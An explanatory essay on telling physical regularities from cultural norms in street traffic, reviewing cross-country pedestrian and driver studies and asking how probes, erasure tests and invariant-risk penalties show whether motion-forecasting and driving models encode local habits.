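# Do learned models encode cultural norms of decision-making or only physical regularities, and how can the difference be tested?

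## What separates a physical regularity from a cultural norm

Whether a car can stop in time for a person waiting to cross the road depends on its speed, its brakes and the road surface. Whether the driver does stop depends a good deal on the place, because drivers usually give way in some places and usually carry on in others. Companies and researchers train computer models on large collections of recorded encounters like this one, to steer self-driving cars or to predict what the people around them will do. The recordings contain both the physical regularity and the cultural norm, with no labels to tell them apart. The difference matters when a model is used outside the region it came from, because brakes work the same way there but drivers may follow different norms about giving way.

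A car's stopping distance sets a physical limit on what its driver can do. Driving Theory 4 All's *Learning to drive* reproduces a table of stopping distances from the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road. At 30 mph, a car travels 9 metres while the driver reacts and another 14 while braking, for a total of 23 metres. At 20 mph the total is 12 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres in front of a car doing 30 mph, the car will reach that spot before it stops, whatever local drivers think of pedestrians. This is forced motion, because mechanics allows only one outcome. If the pedestrian steps out 60 metres ahead, the driver has a free choice, because they could stop or carry on.

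The line between a physical regularity and a cultural norm is blurred. The Highway Code assumes a reaction time of 0.67 seconds, according to *Stopping distances*, a page from the road-safety charity Brake. A literature review that Brake commissioned from the research body TRL found an average of 1.5 seconds, which adds 11 metres to the stopping distance at 30 mph. Whether a car at that speed can stop for something between 23 and 34 metres away therefore depends on who is driving. Drivers also choose their speed. At 20 mph they can stop in about 12 metres, so what looks like a physical limit on stopping is partly the result of a driver's habits a few seconds earlier.

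### Five kinds of pattern

A model could pick up at least five kinds of pattern from street recordings.

| Kind | What holds it in place | Driving | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical regularity | Mechanics and the limits of bodies and vehicles | Braking distance grows with speed | A walker needs several seconds to cross two lanes |
| Codified rule | A written law or regulation | A speed limit | A ban on crossing against a red signal, in countries that have one |
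| Convention | Each person does it because the others do | Keeping to the right | Stepping to the usual side when two people meet head-on |
| Cultural norm | People follow it and expect it of one another | Giving way to someone waiting at a kerb | Not staring at a passer-by |
| Local cue | Nothing: it goes with the region but causes no behaviour there | The colour of road signs | The pattern of the paving |

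The rows differ in what would have to change for the behaviour to change. Cars with worse brakes stop later. If a speed limit is raised, many people will drive faster. Keeping right would make no sense if everybody else moved to the left, and giving way at the kerb would gradually disappear if drivers no longer expected it of each other. Repainting the road signs would not change how people drive, but a model that relied on the old colour might make wrong predictions.

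One behaviour can belong in more than one row. Keeping right, for example, is a convention that most countries have also written into law. Roadside objects can have legal meaning too. *Control of the vehicle rules 117 to 126*, part of the Highway Code, forbids drivers to exceed the speed limit and states that street lights generally mean a limit of 30 mph. A model that predicts slower cars near lamp posts has therefore learned a pattern that reflects British law. In a country without that rule, the same lamp posts would be only a local cue.

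The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known definition of a convention in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention when five things hold and everyone knows that they hold:

1. Everyone conforms.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
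4. Everyone prefers general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform.
5. There is an incompatible alternative that everyone would prefer to see followed if at least all but one followed that instead.

The fifth clause requires conventions to be arbitrary. Driving on the left would work just as well, and drivers keep right because other drivers do.

In *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms for situations where people's interests partly conflict but all could gain from cooperation. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies and prefer to follow it provided they believe both that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people conform only if they also think that those around them may punish a breach or reward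 compliance. Any punishment is informal, from gossip to ostracism, whereas the state enforces a law. Because the definition refers to a population, the same rule can be a norm in one country but not in another, and "cultural norm" is a convenient name for a norm that varies in this way.

Priority at the kerb is hard to classify. Lewis's framework includes games with some conflict, such as when a phone call drops and each person would rather the other paid to ring back, but would sooner pay than lose the conversation. Similarly, a driver and a walker would each like to go first, but both prefer either order to a standoff or a collision. On that reading, priority at the kerb is a convention. But the walker will rarely step in front of a moving car, so a driver who carries on loses nothing. When drivers stop without a law requiring it, Bicchieri's conditions explain it better, because the drivers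 have seen others stop and think people expect it of them. Some philosophers doubt that there is a sharp line between what is conventional and what is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Cailin O'Connor, who measures how arbitrary a solution is on a continuous scale and expects that "almost everything is at least a little conventional".

### What people do and what they think they ought to do

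Bicchieri's definition of a norm depends on people's beliefs, which a camera can't record. *The Rules We Live By* gives the example of people in Pittsburgh wearing coats in winter. Everyone expects them to, but the expectation doesn't affect their choice, because they would wear coats even if nobody else did. On video, this behavior looks as regular as courtesy does.

Prohibitions are even harder to identify from video, because obeying them leaves nothing to film. If people don't stare at those they pass, the video cannot show whether they are following a rule or are just not interested. People may also avoid situations where a norm would apply. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return. Similarly, if pedestrians have learned to avoid a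 certain crossing, a year of video will contain hardly any drivers giving way there, but this would not show that drivers see no duty to do so.

When drivers do stop, their reasons can also differ. One may stop out of kindness, one from fear of a fine, and one because people there expect it. To distinguish these motives, somebody would have to change the expectations and observe the result. If drivers learned that nobody else stops on that road, those who had stopped only because of the norm would no longer do so, while those who stopped out of kindness would continue. Ordinary recordings seldom contain such an experiment.

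People often move from what is usual to what is right without noticing, which Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, calls an ingrained tendency. It is easy to make the same mistake when interpreting a model. If most drivers in the data roll through a stop sign, an accurate model will predict that drivers roll through. The prediction is correct about frequency, but it doesn't show whether people approve of the behaviour. A model trained only on recordings of movement can learn at most the behavioural half of a norm, namely which choice people make and in what circumstances.

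### Learned models and world models

A learned model is a system whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing by hand. Two types matter for the street. A policy chooses actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it as a mapping from the history of observations and actions so far, $h_t$, and the task, $g$, to a probability for each possible action $a_t$. The usual way to train one from human demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ until the recorded actions come out as probable as possible:

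$$\max_\theta \sum \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g)$$

A world model predicts how the scene will develop, often given an action. The objective has the same form, with the next observation $o_{t+1}$ in place of the action:

$$\max_\theta \sum \log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

For both physical regularities and cultural norms, the training target is whatever happened next in the recording. If drivers stopped in eight out of ten otherwise identical scenes, the model scores highest when it gives stopping a probability of 80 per cent, regardless of whether brakes, law or manners produced that figure.

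Mixed data complicate this, because a policy trained on several people's demonstrations may, as Zhu points out, reflect a mixture of their behaviours. Suppose two towns supply equal amounts of data, and 90 per cent of drivers give way in one but only 10 per cent in the other. A model with no information about the town will predict that 50 per cent give way, which is wrong in both. Zhu's equations also include a variable for the environment, which the model does not receive directly and has to infer from the history. If the preceding seconds of video reveal which town it is, the model can predict a separate rate for each.

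In street traffic, social knowledge can't be left to the policy alone. Pedestrians and other drivers are part of the car's environment, so a world model has to predict their choices as well as the physics. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics*, argue that current systems may forecast how a physical system evolves under given actions but struggle to forecast which actions people will choose, and they give urban traffic as one example. They add that video generators have no explicit mechanism for social context. This is true of the design, but it does not settle what such a model contains, because even without that mechanism a generator gets a worse score when it shows a driver carrying on where the recorded driver stopped.

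The robotaxi operator Waymo's World Model generates synthetic camera and lidar data for simulated drives, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Engineers can change what the car does and replay the scene. They can also set how other road users behave, but then any habit those road users show comes from the engineer and is not evidence about the model. Realistic video is also weak evidence. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, warns that a plausible-looking video does not demonstrate that a model captures the effects of a robot's actions, and the same caution applies to simulated pedestrians that look plausible.

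### Four strengths of "encode"

"The model encodes a norm" can mean four things, and each needs its own evidence.

In the weakest sense, a model encodes a norm if its predictions of who gives way match what people in that place do. A model that always guesses 80 per cent would meet this standard on average in a town where 80 per cent of drivers stop, and a model that relies on the colour of the signs might too.

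A different claim is that the model holds information about the norm. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property, such as the local custom, off the model's internal activity. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) defines information as mutual information, $I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. By this measure, almost anything carries information about almost anything else. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink at the factory that printed it.

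A third claim is therefore needed, that the model uses the information. Yetman's map would still contain the street plan if its owner could only mop up milk with it, but it would not guide anyone. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about probes, which can detect information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. To show that a model uses information, researchers have to alter or erase it and see whether the output changes. Elazar and colleagues did this for language models in 2021, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts. They erased a property from the model's internal activity and, as a control, erased the same number of randomly chosen directions. How well a probe could read a property was uncorrelated with how much the property mattered to the task. Erasing information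 by knocking out neurons can damage more than the intended target because, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, single neurons often take part in several concepts. Still, "encode" is best reserved for this third claim, that the model holds the information in a form that changes its output when the information changes.

The strongest claim is that the model switches norms when the place changes. A model trained in one city may well apply that city's habit of giving way everywhere. To switch, it needs some indication of where it is, and its predictions about giving way must then change to match the local habit while its predictions about braking stay the same.

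Models therefore fall on a range between learning only physics and learning culture too. At one end, a model would predict stopping distances and walking speeds correctly but treat every free choice as a toss-up. At the other, its predictions of every informal habit would vary with the place. A single model can also sit at different points for different habits, predicting well who goes first at a kerb but poorly how much room people leave each other on a pavement. The model trained in one city falls somewhere in the middle, because it has learned that city's habits but applies them everywhere, as if they were physical regularities.

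## How human behaviour on roads and pavements differs between countries

A model can learn local norms only if behaviour differs enough between places to show in recordings. Researchers have measured such differences in how closely people follow each other in single file, how often they cross on red and how they drive. These differences may have nothing to do with culture, because roads, traffic, vehicles, policing, age and body size also vary between countries.

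### Walking in single file

Experiments in which people walk in single file round a closed track remove most of the differences between streets. Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty (2009), in *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures*, went to Kanpur, India, to repeat an earlier German experiment of this kind. They used chairs and ropes to build an oval track 17.3 metres long and too narrow for overtaking. Groups of up to 34 people were told to walk round it without overtaking or pushing, and the researchers used a camera to time them over a two-metre stretch.

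People walking alone on the track averaged 1.27 metres per second in India and 1.24 in Germany, a difference small enough to be due to chance. As the track filled up, both groups slowed down, but the Germans slowed down more.

Researchers call the relation between speed and crowding the fundamental diagram. Its general shape is largely mechanical, because nobody can step into space that the person in front still occupies, so steps get shorter as the line fills. In a crowded line, the distance $h$ from one walker to the next rises roughly in a straight line with speed $v$:

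$$h = a + bv$$

Here $a$ is the room each person takes up when the line has stopped, and $b$ is the extra room they keep for each additional metre per second. The density $\rho$, in people per metre, is $1/h$, which gives speed as a function of density:

$$v = \frac{1}{b}\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - a\right)$$

Once people are close enough to get in each other's way, their speed drops steeply as more join, then more gradually. The values of $a$ and $b$ can partly depend on habit. Chattaraj and colleagues found that the Indian group stood closer together when stopped (0.22 metres against 0.36) and added less space as they sped up.

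*Properties of pedestrians walking in line* (Jelić, Appert-Rolland and colleagues, 2018) used motion capture to track up to 28 people walking in a ring in France. They walked at their own pace with more than 3 metres of space ahead, slowed a little between 3 and 1.1 metres, and slowed sharply below 1.1 metres. Of the three countries compared, the French kept the most room at a standstill but changed speed the most when the space in front of them changed. The paper calls the cultural differences weak, because in all three countries speed varied linearly with distance once people were less than a metre apart.

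Bilintoh and Zhang (2022), in *Experimental examination of the alleged influence of cultural differences*, examined whether culture causes the differences between countries. They had groups of 10 to 60 people walk round a 25.7-metre track at a school in Ghana in 2021 and compared the results with an earlier Chinese experiment. With 20 people on the track, the Chinese participants walked at 0.65 to 0.69 metres per second and the Ghanaians at 0.51 to 0.62. The table compares the five countries, and its last column is calculated from each fitted line.

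| Country | Room at a standstill, $a$ (m) | Extra room per m/s, $b$ (s) | Speed when walkers are 0.8 m apart (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| China | 0.29 | 1.04 | 0.49 |
| France | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Ghana | 0.31 to 0.36 | 0.95 to 1.14 | 0.42 to 0.47 |
| Germany | 0.36 | 1.04 | 0.42 |

The figures for Ghana are ranges because Bilintoh and Zhang's tables are inconsistent with each other. Walkers in four of the five countries have similar speeds, and those in India are much faster. But the Indian walkers were all men, while the German group included both sexes. This may matter a great deal, because at the same spacing, Bilintoh and Zhang's fitted lines give about 0.67 metres per second for all-male and all-female groups but only 0.45 for mixed ones. That gap is as large as the one between India and Germany. Bilintoh and Zhang attribute the slower pace of mixed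 groups to social conventions, so a norm may still affect speed, but it would concern men and women walking together, not a general Indian or German way of walking.

The studies also considered explanations other than culture. Chattaraj and colleagues doubled the length of the track in India and got almost the same line, and a longer track made no significant difference in Ghana either. Bilintoh and Zhang concluded that body size had no significant effect, but they used published averages of body mass index instead of measuring the walkers. They couldn't analyse age, and they say only that culture may be one reason for the differences.

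### Crossing on red

The differences at red lights are much larger. *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* (Pelé, Bellut and colleagues, 2017) compares pedestrians filmed at three crossings in Strasbourg, France, and four in Nagoya, Japan. In Strasbourg, 41.9 per cent of 3,814 crossings were on red, compared with 2.1 per cent of 1,631 in Nagoya. Many of these people had arrived on green and had no decision to make. Among those who arrived on red, 76.3 per cent crossed before the light changed in Strasbourg and 5.7 per cent in Nagoya. The paper counts crossing on red as illegal in both cities, so the difference is in how far people follow the rule.

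Pelé and colleagues addressed several other possible explanations for the difference between the cities. All seven sites had a speed limit of 50 km/h and similar numbers of pedestrians, and none had a button to request a green light. The statistical analysis accounted for the number of lanes and for each person's sex, estimated age and whether they were with others. Men crossed on red more often than women (40.6 per cent against 25.7 across both cities), people in their twenties did so more than other age groups, and people did so less on wide roads. But the difference between the cities was 40 percentage points, compared with 15 between men and women.

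Pelé and colleagues did not include the volume of traffic, the length of the red phase or the chance of a fine in this analysis. Any of these could account for part of the gap, since people have more reason to cross when the red light is long and the road is empty. Two cities also can't represent two countries, and Pelé and colleagues call for observations at more sites in both. Even so, only a very large difference in traffic or policing could explain the whole gap between 5.7 and 76.3 per cent.

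The study also looked at how people respond to one another. When the light turned green, the first person to leave the kerb was slower in Nagoya than in Strasbourg, but those behind followed more quickly. When someone crossed on red, people in Strasbourg were twice as likely to follow as people in Nagoya. Pelé and colleagues conclude that the Japanese conform more, except when conforming would mean breaking a rule.

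Part of their evidence for stronger conformity in Japan is weaker than it looks. An earlier study by the same group found that 67 per cent of people with nobody near them crossed on red in France and 6.9 per cent in Japan. Relative to those figures, the rate when others were present was 37 per cent lower in France and 70 per cent lower in Japan. In percentage points, though, the rate fell by 25 in France and by only 5 in Japan, so which country looks more conformist depends on the measure.

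A follow-up simulation, *Decision-making processes underlying pedestrian behaviours at signalised crossings*, suggests that Japanese pedestrians responded both to how many people had already set off and to how many were still waiting at the red light, while French pedestrians responded only to those who had set off. If so, a model trained in Strasbourg could leave out the number of people waiting and lose little accuracy there, but it would need that number in Nagoya.

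### Choosing a gap in traffic

On a road without signals, a pedestrian must decide which gap between cars is long enough to cross. Virtual reality lets researchers test people in two countries on exactly the same road. In *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings of 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo, partly to see whether a model trained on one group would work for the other. Participants wore headsets and physically walked across a virtual two-lane street. Cars came from both directions at 30 km/h, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds.

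The median gap that people accepted was 6.5 seconds in both Japan and Germany. The Japanese participants varied less in the gaps they accepted, tended to let more gaps go by, and waited longer, with a median of 12.7 seconds against 9.5 for the Germans. They also walked slightly faster than the Germans, so needing more time to cross does not explain their longer waits. The researchers found much the same thing when they repeated the analysis with participants from the same age range, and concluded that the cause was cultural.

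They overlook, however, that Japan drives on the left and Germany on the right, so a single virtual street cannot be equally familiar to both groups. In the paper's worked example, the car in the nearer lane comes from the pedestrian's left, as it would in Germany. People in Tokyo may have waited longer simply because the traffic was coming from an unfamiliar side. The same problem affects *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024), a virtual-reality study in which Spanish participants took more risks than Australians. Spain and Australia also drive on opposite sides. Keeping the road identical removes differences in road design, but it can introduce a confound when the countries drive on different sides.

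In some trials, virtual pedestrians crossed alongside the participant. When they stepped into a risky 4-second gap, the median gap that Germans accepted fell from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds. The Japanese median did not change, although the more daring quarter of Japanese participants accepted shorter gaps. This fits the finding from Nagoya that people there seldom follow someone who crosses on red. The side of the road that traffic uses is a less likely explanation here, because each group is compared with its own behaviour when crossing alone.

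Traffic conditions affect which gaps pedestrians take. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a study by Zafri and colleagues (2020), who filmed 546 pedestrians at six intersections in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Some used a "rolling gap", which means crossing one lane at a time as gaps open. They were more likely to do this in heavy traffic, when gaps were small, and at uncontrolled intersections. Someone comparing Dhaka with a quieter city might conclude that people in Dhaka are more willing to take risks, when this could be the only practical way to cross.

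The widest comparison is *Pedestrian Planet* (Alam, Martens and Bazilinskyy, 2025), which used object-detection software to analyse 4,122 hours of YouTube dashcam footage from 233 countries and territories. It measured how fast people crossed and how long they stood at the roadside before stepping out. The worldwide averages were 1.20 metres per second and 3.18 seconds. Pedestrians in China crossed fastest, at 1.69 metres per second, and those in Qatar waited longest, at 6.44 seconds.

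People in countries with very different roads sometimes hesitated for almost the same time, such as 3.42 seconds in Bangladesh and 3.40 in the Netherlands. Crossing speed was only weakly correlated with a country's income inequality (−0.19) and its road deaths (0.18), each of which accounts for only 3 or 4 per cent of the variation between countries. National averages may hide larger differences between kinds of street, since a Dutch pedestrian at a marked crossing and a Bangladeshi one in heavy traffic may hesitate equally long for different reasons.

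Body size also affects the measured speeds. To convert pixels into metres, the software assumes that each pedestrian is as tall as the national average. If the people filmed in a city are 5 per cent taller than that, their estimated speed is about 5 per cent too low. This kind of error could explain many of the smaller differences between countries, but not the difference between 1.20 and 1.69.

The same footage may allow better comparisons. *A global dataset of continuous urban dashcam driving* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) releases 51,753 segments of it, chosen to show routine driving and exclude crashes. A researcher could select streets with similar widths, signals and traffic from many countries and see how much of the difference in behaviour remains.

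### Driving styles and signals between drivers

Drivers are harder to compare than pedestrians because the traffic around them limits what they can do. *StylePredict* (Chandra, Bera and Manocha, 2020) classified aggressive manoeuvres from vehicle paths in Pittsburgh, New Delhi, Beijing and Singapore. Its method treats traffic as a network and links nearby vehicles. A car that keeps catching up with slower vehicles gains new links quickly, and the method labels this overspeeding, whatever the legal limit. Moving between the edge and the middle of the traffic counts as overtaking, changing lanes or weaving.

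In the American data, 83 per cent of aggressive manoeuvres were overspeeding and the other 17 per cent were sudden lane changes. In the Indian data, overspeeding, overtaking and sudden lane changes each made up 27 per cent, and weaving made up 18 per cent.

The paper describes this as an analysis of different cultures, but its explanation is mostly physical. Drivers have room to speed on an open road but not in dense traffic, where motorcycles and three-wheelers can slip sideways through spaces that a car can't use. Chandra and colleagues did not compare the cities at equal density or with the same mix of vehicles, so their figures cannot show whether drivers in Pittsburgh and New Delhi would behave differently in the same traffic. A learned model that connects weaving with dense traffic and motorcycles, rather than with a local cue such as the look of New Delhi's streets, has found a pattern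 that may hold in other countries.

Signals between drivers are a clearer case of social behaviour, because the meaning of a flash of the lights has no physical basis. *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-Cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews these signals. Two quick flashes mean thank you in Hungary, but in Germany they are mainly a warning. Drivers in India use the horn constantly, including as a greeting, while those in Germany and the Nordic countries rarely use it. The review also cites a comparison by Ehrhardt and colleagues (2024), which found that British drivers expect a car joining a motorway to speed up first, whereas German drivers prefer it to slow down.

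The evidence for many of these claims is thin. The review draws on blogs as well as research, and it gives no source for its claim that Chinese drivers on a main road commonly slow down to let others in even when they have priority. Dong and colleagues say that studies of light signals and gestures are rare, and that most cross-cultural research on driving relies on questionnaires or simulators. The habits that depend least on physics are therefore among the least recorded, and a model trained on video may have few examples of them to learn from.

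Differences in behaviour can also come from the law. Germany and the Nordic countries allow drivers to use the horn only as a warning, so their quiet streets could reflect the law as much as a norm. Behaviour also depends on how strictly the police enforce a rule and how strictly drivers think they do. Dong and colleagues report that almost 40 per cent of drivers in Cyprus, Slovenia and the United Kingdom believe they face speed checks often or always, compared with around 5 per cent in Sweden, Denmark and Italy. Yet the same review lists Italy among the countries that enforce speeding penalties rigorously, so official policy is a poor guide to what drivers expect. If recordings showed British drivers keeping to the limit more than Danish ones, fear of a fine could explain it even if both groups felt the same about speeding. Neither the red-light study nor the comparison of driving styles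 measured how likely people thought a fine was.

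## What data from one region or several can reveal in principle

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, its driver takes one second to react, and its brakes slow it at 4 m/s². It travels 10 metres before the brakes come on and $v^2/2a = 10^2/(2 \times 4) = 12.5$ metres afterwards, so it needs 22.5 metres to stop. If a pedestrian wants to cross 15 metres ahead, the driver cannot stop in time in any region. If the pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, the driver can stop, and whether the driver does so depends on what drivers in that region usually do. Suppose 80 per cent give way in region A and 30 per cent in region B.

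A model trained on recordings from A will learn that nobody stops at 15 metres and that 80 per cent stop at 40 metres. Both patterns hold throughout its data, and nothing in the data shows that only one of them also holds in B. In B, the model's prediction about braking at 15 metres will be right, but its estimate of how many give way at 40 metres will be 50 percentage points too high.

A model cannot reliably tell physical regularities from norms by how predictable they are. People follow some norms almost all the time. In Nagoya, for example, 94 per cent of the pedestrians who arrived on red waited for the light to change. Physical outcomes can also look random if the camera misses their cause, such as worn tyres.

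A second model, trained on an equal mixture of recordings from A and B with no labels or other sign of where each came from, will predict that 55 per cent of drivers stop at 40 metres. That is 25 points too low for A and 25 too high for B. A third model, which can infer the region from the rest of the scene, will predict 80 per cent in A and 30 per cent in B.

| Model | Predicted to stop at 15 m | Predicted to stop at 40 m in A | Predicted to stop at 40 m in B | Correct guesses at 40 m in A | Correct guesses at 40 m in B |
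|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A only | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Trained on the mixture, region unknown | 0% | 55% | 55% | 80% | 30% |
| Trained on the mixture, infers the region | 0% | 80% | 30% | 80% | 70% |

The last two columns show how often each model is right when it has to name the likelier outcome. All three score 80 per cent in A. Comparing predicted probabilities with actual rates is a finer test, and it would show that the second model's probabilities are wrong. But no test confined to A can distinguish the first model from the third, because they make the same predictions there.

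### How a model could tell where it is

The third model might infer the region from the drivers it has already seen. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to A and B, and then ten drivers approach a waiting pedestrian from 40 metres away and eight of them stop. That result is about 209 times as likely in A as in B, so the model should predict a rate very close to 80 per cent. If the two regions' rates were 80 and 70 per cent, the same result would be only 1.3 times as likely in A as in B. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) reports the same effect in a small artificial dataset, where more similar environments took more samples to tell apart.

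In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) built a model that takes in examples from its current setting as they arrive. It made better predictions in unfamiliar settings, even though the examples came without the right answers. Video gives a model more information than such examples, because it also shows what earlier drivers did.

The model could also use the colour of the road signs, which is quicker but stops working if someone repaints them. As long as sign colour and driver behaviour always vary together in the recordings, a model that relies on sign colour can score as well as one that relies on the drivers' behaviour.

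If each recording shows a single driver and gives no hint of the place, the model can't discover that there are two regions. An equal mix of recordings from a region where 80 per cent of drivers stop and one where 30 per cent stop looks exactly like data from a single region where 55 per cent stop. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that if nobody has recorded which environment each example came from, it is impossible to learn which features are stable across environments without further assumptions or information.

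### Invariant variables, motion styles and spurious features

When researchers do know where each recording was made, they can look for patterns that hold at every site. Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, applied this idea to models that predict where people will walk. They sort the hidden influences on movement into three groups:

- **Invariant variables** are the physical laws that apply to everyone everywhere.
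- **Motion styles** vary from site to site and do affect movement, such as the distance people keep from each other or the side they pass on.
- **Spurious features** go along with certain movements but don't cause them, much like local cues.

Measurement noise is their main example of a spurious feature. In a crowd, people block the camera's view of one another and also swerve more, so noisy measurements and curved paths tend to occur together. A model may therefore use noise to predict swerving, and then fail when an update to the tracking software changes the noise.

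Researchers usually merge the recordings from all sites into one dataset. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that this destroys information about which patterns are stable. They imagine a model that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them. If 80 per cent of cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90 per cent from another do, the difference suggests that pasture is an unreliable sign of a cow, but shuffling the two sets together hides that difference.

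Liu and colleagues keep the sites separate and train the model with a penalty that comes from this earlier work:

$$\min_{\phi,\,g}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{K} R_e(\phi,g) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{K} \left\|\nabla_g R_e(\phi,g)\right\|^2$$

$K$ is the number of training sites, and $e$ stands for each site in turn. The encoder $\phi$ turns a person's past path into a short list of numbers, and the decoder $g$ turns that list into a predicted path. $R_e(\phi,g)$ is the average prediction error at site $e$. The gradient $\nabla_g R_e$ measures how much a slight adjustment to the decoder would change that error, and the bars with the small 2 mean its squared length. The weight of the penalty is $\lambda$, and when $\lambda = 0$, only the prediction error is left.

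If the gradient is zero at a site, no small adjustment to the decoder would improve predictions there. The penalty therefore favours encoders that let one decoder work at every site. A feature that needs different decoders in Zurich and Nicosia adds to the penalty, so training tends to remove it.

### Why the penalty removes norms as well as cues

The yielding example shows what this does to a norm. Arjovsky and colleagues use a simpler version of the penalty, in which the only adjustable part is a number $w$, set to 1, that multiplies the model's output. Let $z$ be the predicted log-odds that a driver 40 metres away will stop, $\sigma(z)$ the same prediction as a probability, and $p_e$ the true rate in region $e$. With the usual log loss, the gradient for these scenes is

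$$\left.\frac{\partial R_e}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1} = z\,(\sigma(z) - p_e)$$

The penalty is zero if the prediction is correct for the region or if $z = 0$. One prediction can't equal both 80 and 30 per cent, so the penalty is zero in both regions only when the log-odds $z$ are zero, which means a probability of 50 per cent. At 15 metres, nobody stops in either region, so the model can predict this correctly without penalty. With a heavy enough penalty, the model therefore captures how cars brake but predicts a 50 per cent chance of giving way in both regions. That prediction is 30 percentage points too low in A and 20 too high in B, which is no better overall than the 55 per cent from ordinary training.

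The penalty removes measurement noise as a cue for the same reason. If noise correlates with swerving more strongly at one site than at another, no single way of using it suits both. The penalty depends only on whether a relation changes between sites, not on why, so it can't keep a norm while removing a cue that varies just as much. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model wrongly drops the motion styles and that its predictions may suffer even at the sites it trained on.

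The penalty can also fail when the model can tell the regions apart. Suppose it can see the road signs, which are blue in A and green in B, and predicts 80 per cent with blue signs and 30 per cent with green. Its predictions are then correct in both regions, so the penalty is zero. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) explains that the method compares environments only where the model represents their inputs in the same way. If the signs always reveal the region, the two sets of inputs never overlap, and the penalty removes neither the norm nor the dependence on sign colour.

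To bring the styles back, Liu and colleagues add a second encoder, $\psi$. The first encoder sees only a person's recent path $x$, which may end before they have come near anyone else. The second sees one or more longer recordings $o$ from the same site, in which the local style is visible. The model then combines the two:

$$z = \phi(x), \quad c = \psi(o), \quad \tilde{z} = f(z,c) + z, \quad \hat{y} = g(\tilde{z})$$

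In these equations, $z$ stands for the invariant features, not the log-odds above, and $c$ stands for the style. A small network $f$ computes how the style should change the invariant features, and the decoder turns the modified features $\tilde{z}$ into the predicted path $\hat{y}$.

The researchers start by training the first encoder and the decoder with the penalty. They then train the style encoder to give similar outputs for scenes from the same site and different outputs for different sites. Finally, they freeze the first encoder and train everything else together. In the yielding example, $\phi$ would supply the braking and $\psi$ would supply the local rate of giving way, if it had recordings of drivers there.

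### The experiments with simulated walkers

Liu and colleagues first tested the penalty against a false cue, using recordings of pedestrians from five locations. The cue was an extra input to the model, a noise level that rose with the curvature of each path. In testing, they made this input up to eight times stronger than its maximum in training. Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Schulte and colleagues (2023) reran the comparison with the published code in *Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting*. At the highest strength used in training, the average error was 0.80 with ordinary training and 0.91 with one version of the penalised model. At eight times that strength, the errors were 2.68 and 1.27. The penalty therefore made predictions slightly less accurate in familiar conditions but much more accurate when the cue changed.

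For motion styles, the researchers used a simulator in which agents cross a circle while avoiding one another. In the three training environments, the agents stayed at least 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 metres apart. The researchers then tested the models with minimum distances of 0.4 metres, which is within the training range, and 0.6 metres or more, which is outside it. The errors are averages over five training runs.

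| Model | Training distances | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.192 | 0.309 |
| Penalty only | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.191 | 0.309 |
| Style encoder only | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.242 |
| Penalty and style encoder | 0.065 | 0.069 | 0.107 | 0.221 |

The penalty made no difference on its own. Nearly all the improvement at 0.6 metres came from the style encoder, which cut the error from 0.192 to 0.112. Adding the penalty lowered it to 0.107, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. Unlike the ordinary model, the style encoder also received extra recordings showing how far apart the agents kept. This information may account for part of the encoder's lead, and would also explain why it did so much better on the distances used in training.

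Even the combined model's error grew as distances moved further outside its training range, and at 0.8 metres it was more than three times the training error. If the same held for countries, a model trained on several of them would work well for a country whose habits fall between theirs, but not for one whose habits are more extreme than any in its training data.

Liu and colleagues took a predicted path for two agents and adjusted it step by step to match the style of a reference scene. The prediction moved towards the true path when the reference came from the correct environment, and towards the wrong style when the agents in the reference kept closer together. This is only one example, but it suggests that the style encoder had picked up the separation distance rather than some unrelated feature of the environments.

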